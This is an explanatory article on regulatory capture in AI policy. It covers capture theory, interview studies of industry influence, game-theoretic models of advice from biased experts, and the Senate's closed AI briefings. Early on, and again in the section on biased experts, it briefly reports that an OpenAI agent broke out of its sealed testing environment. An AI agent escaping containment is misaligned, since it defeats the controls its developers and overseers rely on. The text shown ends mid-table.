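# Regulatory capture concerns about AI safety advocacy and expert briefings to government

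## What is regulatory capture, and how can it be told apart from ordinary influence?

Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest, usually the regulated industry, influences the people who make or enforce the rules, and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. It has since become a common charge in arguments over artificial intelligence. Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI systems need advice from people who understand them, and many of those people work for the companies that build them.

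A planned meeting in Washington shows why a charge of regulatory capture is hard to judge. In late July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that the visit came days after an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke out of the sealed-off environment where the company was testing it.

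As head of the company, Altman is one of the best people for a senator to ask how that happened, but he also has a large stake in what Congress does next. If he explains the failure accurately and Warner's staff write a better rule as a result, the public has gained from OpenAI's access. If the conversation steers the staff away from a rule that would have protected people, that is capture. If the meeting changes nothing, outsiders may still suspect capture because he met a senator who could regulate his company. The entry in the senator's diary would be the same in all three cases.

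A witness can also both inform a committee and lobby it. A former congressional staffer described such a hearing to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), whose *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is the fullest study of capture in American AI policy. A cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and sent them to testify. They gave the committee "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company.

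### From keeping rivals out to keeping rules weak

People suspected regulators of serving the industries they oversaw before there was a theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission enforcing the Act satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the first national regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected the railroads to do so.

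The economist George Stigler set out the theory in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*. He started from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm shares, and argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. They might seek four favours from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and price-fixing with the force of law. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has been associated with him since.

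Control of entry is the favour that matters most to the AI debate. Stigler argued that an industry would prefer it to cash because cash attracts newcomers, who then claim a share. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

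He also tried a statistical test. Railroads disliked competition from trucks, and by the early 1930s every state limited how large and heavy a truck could be. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Comparing the states, Stigler estimated the equation

weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a good surface).

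Farmers wanted heavy trucks, railroads with long hauls had less to fear from them, and good roads could bear the weight, so he expected b, c and d to be positive, and they were. The equation accounted for about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled trucks. This fits the theory but does not show that railroads got legislators to write the limits. The equation includes road quality because the public had its own reason to keep heavy trucks off weak roads.

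On this account, voters tolerate such rules because voting on every issue would be far too burdensome, so they leave the details to representatives with wide discretion. Dickinson (2026) applies the same logic to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that a badly designed technology rule spreads its costs thinly over the public and concentrates its benefits on a few firms, so the largest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rely mostly on the general law of contract, injury and fraud instead. Even in Stigler's classic theory, however, the largest companies do not always benefit most. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that under the oil programme the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest.

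Later scholars widened the idea. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed work on the revolving door (staff moving between government and the industry it regulates), lobbying by supplying information, coercive pressure and influence over committees. Carpenter and Moss added corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced when strong rules would have served the public better. Their examples include rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s by two federal banking agencies that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, they judge that industries now probably push to shrink regulation considerably more often than to expand it. So a company can capture AI policy by defeating a law as well as by writing one.

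Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express in a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the least net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is weak while B − K − C is at or above η, and strong when it is below. Suppose the benefits are 10, the costs 4 and the threshold 0. If capture causes a loss of 3, the rule is still worth keeping, but if the loss is 7, the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement. Many writers who allege capture recommend deregulation without first establishing that the capture is strong, which they need to do to justify it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

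### A two-part test, and the channels of influence

For AI, Wei and colleagues reduce this literature to two conditions. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers through an identifiable mechanism. A foolish AI law that no company wanted is therefore a policy failure but not capture. Lobbying is ordinary influence if it leads to a good law, or if it seeks a bad law that never passes. The harm may lie in the content of a rule, such as one too weak to protect anybody, in its enforcement, as when officials make an exception for a favoured firm, or in the structure of government, as when an agency lacks the money to do its job.

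The first condition is harder to apply than it seems because people want different things from regulation. Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a meeting between a company and a senator and still disagree about whether it led to capture, if one cares most about cheap and open technology and the other about keeping dangerous systems under control.

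The most familiar mechanism of regulatory capture is what Wei and colleagues call personal engagement, which covers lobbying, testimony, private meetings and dinners. According to figures they cite, industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Companies can also shape incentives through campaign donations or the revolving door. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements.

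Information capture shapes what officials know. One form is agenda-setting, which influences which problems and remedies officials consider. For example, company representatives regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and discussions that start with this claim tend to stay focused on it. Another form is managing what information is available. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Too much material can also overwhelm officials, though only one interviewee thought this was important.

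Cultural capture works through shared background, social ties and status, and can happen without payment or pressure. A think-tank employee in Europe described politicians who echo an executive's views because they want to be seen near "the cool tech CEO". Capture can also happen indirectly, through universities, journalists, auditors and think tanks. Academics who study large models often depend on companies for computing power, and one interviewee worried that this favours research that is useful to those companies.

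Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, to learn which of these channels mattered most. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers and think-tank staff. Four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. Interviewees identified agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed the use of AI rules against competitors. Most also did not believe that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many thought industry influence was uncomfortably high.

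These counts show how many experts had a channel in mind, not how much any channel changed a law. Wei and colleagues found their interviewees through lists, searches and referrals, so the sample was not random, and they approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked only about harmful influence, and they showed each interviewee a table of mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, which probably prompted some of the answers. No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The study is good evidence of which channels informed outsiders had in mind in early 2024.

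### What would count as evidence

In September 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks on AI, and OpenAI remained the most supportive of the talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). If the talks led to a law that suited OpenAI, many people would consider that enough to prove regulatory capture.

Carpenter and Moss call a rule's benefit to industry "deeply insufficient" evidence of capture. A rule can suit a company by coincidence, through a drafting mistake, or because it is good for both the public and the company. Stigler's method makes it easy to mistake these cases for capture, since he proposed deducing a law's purpose from its effects. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*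 (2013), Carpenter argues that several generations of researchers have shown that official decisions tend to match what an industry wanted, but few have shown that the match was due to capture rather than representation or overlapping interests.

Inferring capture from the fact that a decision benefits established firms can be wrong. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and scholars commonly attribute this to established stations wanting to keep competitors off the air. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the historical record and found no evidence that broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence. Listeners, manufacturers and every other major interest group had supported the refusal because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

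The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and he concluded that the standard now protected them from newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many points at which Congress can block a change, or broad public support for the standard could each explain why the firms stopped asking. An AI developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities is in a similar position. A law requiring these tests would cost it little and might burden its rivals, but testing might still be a good idea.

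Carpenter and Moss argue that the accuser should instead show three things. The first is what the public interest is, stated in a form that evidence or argument could defeat. The second is that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. The third is that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Choosing the benchmark is difficult. In a short essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. If an agency then drifts from the statute toward the industry, that drift needs explaining. This benchmark works for drugs or aviation but is of little use for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive statute on it. Critics have to commit to some other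 benchmark before they know which companies like the result.

Suppose a bill would require outside experts to test a model before its release. Senate staff meet a developer, and the next draft lets developers do the testing themselves. To call this capture, a critic would need a reason, stated beforehand, why outside testing serves the public better. The critic would also need both drafts and some evidence of the cause, such as an email or the developer's proposed wording appearing in the bill. The critic would then have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a lack of competent outside testers or a request for the same change from a group with no money at stake. A closed briefing, where experts inform lawmakers without press, public or a full published record, leaves very little of this evidence for anyone to check.

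Hardly any historical case meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the airline board that Stigler cited comes closest among American cases, but even there they find it hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy. They admit that requiring intent will make them miss real cases, and accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. Wei and colleagues don't list intent as a separate requirement, which makes their test easier to apply where most influence happens in private. The two approaches differ most on cultural capture, because an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook may not know it, and the industry may never have planned it.

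In technical fields, officials who need specialised information from companies may make decisions that favour those companies even while pursuing the public interest as best they can. Nolan McCarty shows this in a formal model that Moss and Carpenter summarise. Such decisions may sometimes be better than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated. Reliance on company experts is therefore a reason to examine a decision more closely, but it does not prove capture.

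### When it only looks like capture

According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. This judgement about motive may well be right, but it does not show that the companies changed any policy or that such a change harmed the public, so both halves of the test remain open.

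The appearance of capture still has consequences. A rule is legitimate when even people who dislike it accept that it was made fairly, and they are less likely to accept this if they think the regulated company wrote it. Carpenter and Moss argue that the widespread belief in capture weakens trust in government and feeds a sense that the political system cannot meet the challenges it faces. Even a sound AI safety law would be easier to repeal if voters believed that OpenAI had designed it for its own benefit.

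Governments concern themselves with conflicts of interest, which are financial or professional stakes that could bias an adviser's judgement, whether or not they do. An adviser who declares shares in an AI company is alerting officials to possible bias, not admitting wrongdoing. A panel of professors with no shares to declare can appear impartial and still pass on assumptions they picked up from industry funding or from years among company researchers.

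Accusations of capture can themselves be a way to influence policy. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere, particularly those that serve the interests of the companies making them. They also warn that calling a policy captured while it is still being debated can be premature or counterproductive. They cite Adler's (2021) study of Boston's ride-for-hire trade, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

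Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the most capable models. Their chief executives have called for regulation, but Washington is in no hurry to pass it, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worry about rules that only large firms can afford. Some investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have spent money to oppose regulation they consider misguided. AI safety advocates, who work inside or outside the companies, press for measures against severe harm and sometimes want the same rule as a firm that would profit from it. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the three experts named for the September 2026 briefing were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, none of them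 there to speak for a frontier developer. Civil-rights and labour groups want lawmakers to spend more time on discrimination, surveillance and jobs.

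## Why do governments rely on experts with a stake in the outcome?

Governments take advice from AI companies mainly because the companies know things that few other people do. If a committee refused to hear anyone with a financial interest, most of its remaining advisers would have only an outsider's knowledge of the most capable models.

### Where the knowledge is

Developers released 95 notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Companies built 87 of them alone and another five with universities. Universities built one without a company. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that picks notable models by hand for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, so it does not cover every model released.

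Outsiders can also learn less about these models than they once could. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for external researchers to check safety claims. Even extensive testing of a released model may not reveal what dangerous behaviour the developer saw and fixed before release.

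Computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their AI chips, so ownership figures don't show how many they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each developer was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together, the five used only about a third of the world's total. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably used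 fewer than 4 million between them when about 16 million were running. Still, a developer with 1 million could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Some questions about how models behave need experiments on that scale, and very few organisations can run them.

Most people with the right training also join companies. According to Stanford HAI, 442 people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went into industry, universities or government. Industry hired 288 of them, universities 145 and governments nine. Industry's share has fallen from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent because universities have nearly doubled their hiring. That should make academic advisers easier to find, but the nine new specialists in government must be shared among all the agencies of two countries.

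Governments may struggle to find neutral experts even in universities, because many academics work with companies. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language technology. They found at least one author from a company on 27.65 per cent of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Company researchers wrote only 2.68 per cent of the papers on their own, so about a quarter were joint work with researchers outside companies.

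An affiliation on a paper doesn't reveal grants or past jobs. The most detailed evidence on those comes from research on social media, not AI, though several of the same companies are involved. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had funded, employed or collaborated with in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rule. It found such ties on 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent of all 295 mentioned a link anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that the authors could have disclosed.

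Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total years of company support. But well-known authors were the most likely to have ties, and those with six or more papers in these journals almost always did. An official who invites the most prominent researchers in such a field will therefore get mostly people with company ties, even without intending to. Policy documents also cited papers with ties more often, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to better data, publicity or something else.

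A tie to a company doesn't prove bias, and nobody has shown that AI research follows the same pattern. The figures for social media research are probably too low, because public records listed only 14 per cent of the years of company funding that appeared on journal editors' CVs.

### Who can afford to go to Washington

Independent experts exist, but a senator may never meet them. Hiring someone to follow AI bills in Washington costs a start-up with 20 employees about as much as it costs Google, which has far more money. If the start-up's representative wins a better rule, every other start-up benefits, even those that paid nothing. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this is why large, scattered groups spend too little on shared political goals, while a few firms that each have a lot at stake will pay.

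Suppose that a simpler reporting rule would save each of 200 small firms $20,000 a year, and that a full-time representative costs $300,000. Together the firms would save $4 million a year, but none of them would gain by hiring the representative alone. A single company that stood to save $4 million would hire one. Small firms can share the cost through a trade association, but they still have to persuade one another to pay, and an association that also has large members may put the large members' concerns first.

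This problem is even harder for civil-society groups. They have trouble raising money because everyone benefits from a safer product, whether or not they donated to the group that campaigned for it. They also have to hire technical staff from the same small pool as companies that pay much more.

Funding for the research behind the advice is just as lopsided. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues compare the $43.8 billion Meta spent on research and development in 2024 with the $267 million in federal grants for studying misinformation over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's budget goes to building products, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But 1 per cent of that budget would be $438 million, more than the government spent in all four years.

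Independent researchers may also lose access to the data they need. X told some academics to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders had used to track what spread on its platforms. A researcher without data can offer a committee little beyond general concern, while the company can provide figures.

### What a biased expert can credibly say

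Suppose a senator invites a company scientist, knowing that the company has a stake in the answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much an official can learn from such an expert through cheap talk, which means statements that carry no direct penalty or expense for the speaker and that the listener can't check.

In the simplest version, the expert knows the right policy, a number θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The official doesn't know θ and has to choose an action a. The official's loss is (a − θ)², so large mistakes hurt much more than small ones. The expert's loss is (a − θ − b)², so the expert wants an action higher than the right one by b, the expert's bias. For an AI bill, let 0 be the strictest testing rule that could be right and 1 the loosest, and suppose the company wants a rule looser by b than the public does.

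In this model, the scientist can't credibly report exact answers. If b is 0.1 and the senator believes every number, a scientist who knows that the right answer is 0.5 will report 0.6. Once the senator learns to subtract 0.1, the scientist will report 0.7. Each correction leads to more exaggeration, so the senator soon can't learn anything from the numbers.

Rough categories can survive, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, shows step by step. The expert reports only which interval contains the truth, and the official chooses the midpoint of that interval. This works only if an expert whose information falls exactly on the border between two intervals doesn't care which one to report. Otherwise, experts with information close to the border would misreport it. The expert's favourite action at the border, θₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of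 the two neighbouring intervals. With a little algebra, this becomes

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is thus wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this has to equal 1. Since w must be greater than zero, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 0.02, the left side is 0.8 for five intervals and 1.2 for six, so at most five messages are possible. At b = 0.1, it is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two messages are possible, with the boundary between them at 0.3. At b = 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two intervals, which is already too large, so the official learns nothing when b is 0.25 or higher.

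| Bias b | Intervals the expert can report | Official's average loss after listening | Official's average loss if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0–1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

The uneven widths matter most to the senator, who learns more from an admission against the company's interest than from a reassurance. At b = 0.02, a scientist who reports that the model needs the strictest treatment narrows the truth to a band 0.04 wide, while one who gives the most reassuring answer narrows it only to a band 0.36 wide. This depends on knowing which way the company leans. If an incumbent secretly wants strict rules because its rivals can't afford them, the senator should discount its warnings instead.

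Even a company with a large stake in the outcome can be worth hearing. At b = 0.1, the scientist can convey only two messages, but they cut the senator's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The company gains too, because its average loss equals the senator's plus b². Both sides would like the scientist to convey more, but the company's known bias prevents it. The formula gives only the maximum that the expert can convey. Every such game also has an equilibrium in which the expert says nothing useful and the official rightly ignores the expert.

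The last column of the table shows why officials are tempted to let companies write the rules. If the senator let the scientist choose, the scientist would use everything the company knew, but the policy would always be off by b in the company's favour, for a loss of b². At b = 0.1 that is 0.01, about a third of the loss from listening and then deciding. Letting the scientist choose gives the smaller loss only while b is small. The comparison also assumes that b won't grow once nobody can overrule the company.

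The senator can get a more honest answer by asking a question with few possible answers. In an example from Wolitzky, the truth can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. An expert with a bias of 3/16 who knows that the truth is 0 will claim 1/4 if the official believes it. An expert with a bias below 1/8 will tell the truth, because the next value up is further from what the expert wants than the truth is. So after an escape like that of OpenAI's agent, it should be harder for an expert to slant the answer to "Did the agent reach the public internet?" than the answer to "How serious was it?"

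Asking experts for comparisons also helps. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company that would play down every danger might answer honestly about which of two dangers is worse, as long as it would lose equally from rules on either. Chung and Harbaugh tested a similar game in the laboratory, and people behaved largely as the theory predicts. When people knew the expert earned more from one option, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often chose neither.

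Officials can learn more from a briefing when their staff can check the evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that an official can then treat silence as bad news, since a company with good test results would want to show them. But the official has to know that the results exist. Companies disclose so little about how they train their largest models that a senator may not know what to ask for, and is then left with claims that staff can't check.

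### Does a second expert help?

A natural response is to consult more than one expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the theory to an official who hears two experts in turn, with the second knowing what the first said. If both are biased in the same direction, the official never gains by consulting both. If they are biased in opposite directions, the official always gains, although one round of advice still doesn't reveal everything the experts know. That becomes possible when the experts can also rebut each other.

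A panel of scientists from three companies that all want looser rules may teach a committee no more than one of those scientists would. The committee would do better to pair one of them with someone who wants stricter rules, even if that person is also biased. This is a reason to invite AI safety advocates and company scientists together, without having to decide which of them is neutral.

An official who questions two experts separately may in theory learn everything they know. In one such scheme, which Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders", the official acts on the two reports if they match and otherwise takes an action that both experts would hate. Fear of that action keeps both honest. But a Senate committee is unlikely to pass a law that everyone involved considers terrible because two witnesses disagreed. Honest experts on AI also disagree often, so under this scheme they would be punished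 for being uncertain.

The weakest point in applying any of these models to AI is their assumption that the expert knows the truth. A developer may not know why its system behaved as it did, let alone what a system two years from now will do. Unsure experts who want to look competent also have a reason to stay close to what everybody already expects, because a listener may take an extreme forecast as a sign of poor information.

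The models also assume that the official knows each expert's bias. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) drops both assumptions. Its two experts are only partly informed, and only the experts themselves know whether their own bias is moderate or extreme. If the official is worried enough about extreme experts, one adviser can be better than two. A senator is in much the same position when they can't tell whether an academic has had company funding, or how strongly an advocate feels about slowing AI down.

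Experiments suggest that extra experts help only modestly. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson set up a laboratory game with several experts and several issues, in which full honesty was possible in theory. It happened in particular settings, but usually only part of the information got through. The people playing the experts exaggerated, and those playing the officials used different rules of thumb to decide what to believe. Choosing experts who disagree is still a good idea, but a committee shouldn't expect to learn the truth just by hearing both sides.

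### Influence without bad faith

Experts in Crawford and Sobel's model shade the truth on purpose, but much of the influence that worries scholars of capture requires no intent to mislead. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described one route in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An American agency has to consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency overlooked a significant one. Nothing limits how much anyone can send, so a careful company sends everything, in full technical detail, and the agency's staff spend months answering it. Small groups can't keep up and drop out. The agency ends up bargaining over the company's list of problems, even if every page the company sent was accurate.

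Almost none of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought overload was important for AI. This may be because Wagner's mechanism depends on an agency with a legal duty to read comments, and no statute yet gives an agency that duty for frontier AI. A senator at a briefing has no such duty and only an hour or two, so the greater risk is that the first few facts a company chooses to present will take up all the time.

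Research can also be one-sided without anyone being dishonest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for a company funding scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes, without interfering in their work. In their example, manufacturers of drugs for irregular heartbeats supported researchers whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and some of those researchers became leaders in their field. Each may have reported exactly what they found. But a government that later asked the leading specialists for advice would have heard from specialists the manufacturers had chosen to support.

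The choice of statistical standard can also change what a study concludes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers once used a lenient threshold, p < 0.1, when they measured how Facebook benefits well-being. A later study of the 2020 election, by Meta and academics, used a stricter method that corrects for making many comparisons. It found that people who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6 per cent less. The uncorrected p-value was 0.015, which would usually count as significant. After correction it was 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. Both methods are respectable, but a legislator who read only the conclusions wouldn't know that the two studies had used different standards.

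In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in the 2014 book that Carpenter and Moss edited, law professor James Kwak asked why American regulators largely shared bankers' view of finance before the 2008 crash. He suggested that officials are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. This matters most when a question is too technical or uncertain to settle on the evidence, because officials then have to rely on who is speaking.

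AI policy is full of questions that officials can't easily judge for themselves. A Senate aide who hears a famous researcher and an unknown one disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon usually can't check either claim. It's reasonable to trust the researcher with the better reputation, but this favours companies that can hire famous researchers, and it can favour prominent safety advocates too. Kwak acknowledged that cultural capture is hard to prove, because an official who adopts the industry's view may just have heard a good argument.

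### Is biased expertise worth having?

Researchers can rarely measure both what officials gain from an expert's knowledge and what they lose from the same expert's bias. The economist Danielle Li measured both for medical research in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, asks committees of scientists to score grant applications. A reviewer who works on the same topic as an applicant should judge the project better, but may also want the topic to get more money.

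Li linked almost 100,000 applications from 1992 to 2005 to the committees that judged them. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Good scientists get cited more, so simply comparing applicants with more and fewer close reviewers would mislead. Li therefore compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but a different mix of permanent members, who serve for several years, and temporary ones. Permanent and temporary members have similar qualifications, but permanent members have more influence over the result.

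Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. Applicants for these grants usually have substantial results before they apply, and they often publish those results whether or not they get the money. She matched the text of each application to papers that the applicant published soon afterwards and counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

Close reviewers were both biased and better informed. Among applications of equal quality, an extra permanent committee member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by a few per cent, which is less than one percentage point for an application with a one-in-five chance. But committees were also better at telling strong projects from weak ones when a permanent member worked in the area, and this effect was slightly larger. Li estimated that without these reviewers' influence, the quality of NIH-funded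 research would have been about 2 to 3 per cent lower.

This is good evidence that excluding everyone with a stake can make decisions worse, but weaker evidence for trusting AI companies. The NIH already kept out reviewers with direct conflicts of interest, such as an applicant's close collaborators, so Li measured the milder bias that remained, which was scientists' liking for their own subject. An AI company's scientist may own shares that will be worth a great deal if a bill fails. That is a much larger bias (Crawford and Sobel's b), and it could easily cancel the gain from expertise. Li could also check the committees' judgement against papers and citations, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a company's advice improved a senator's AI bill.

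## What happened in the Senate's closed AI briefings?

In the summer of 2023, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich joined Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young in the largest effort yet to teach the United States Senate about AI. They arranged three educational briefings for their colleagues and then nine closed meetings with outside guests, called the AI Insight Forums. Technology executives took most of the seats at the best-attended forum. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, held a much smaller private briefing with no company speakers scheduled.

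### From classified briefing to first forum

About 70 of the 100 senators attended the second of the three summer briefings, a classified session on 11 July 2023. The speakers were officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. They included Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence. The turnout shows that many senators would attend an AI briefing without company executives, although the classified setting may have drawn some of them.

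Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI and promised a series of forums to "supercharge" the committees' work. The fullest public record of the forums is *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), for which Miller collected the guest lists and interviewed attendees.

The first forum met on 13 September 2023. Its 22 guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who owned X. More than 65 senators attended. The organisers kept out the press and the public, and senators could listen but not question the guests. Schumer's office later released written statements from many of the series' speakers, but it published no transcript. Outsiders know about the discussions only through official statements, leaks and what guests told reporters.

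Schumer asked everyone at the table whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023), a law firm's summary, Schumer also reported agreement on federal help for innovation and on guardrails for issues such as bias and worker education.

The show of hands made headlines, but senators learned very little from it, because executives could raise their hands whether they wanted a strict licensing law or a weak federal law to replace stronger state ones. The guests disagreed about how the government should regulate. Some wanted a new AI agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

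### Who had a seat

About 60 per cent of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies. The others included Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild of America, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises the effects of technology on society.

The mix of attendees changed in the eight forums that followed. In the table below, "business" includes anyone from a company, investment firm, consultancy, law firm or trade association.

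| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | From business | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session | 22 | about 13 | 59% |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 | 28% |
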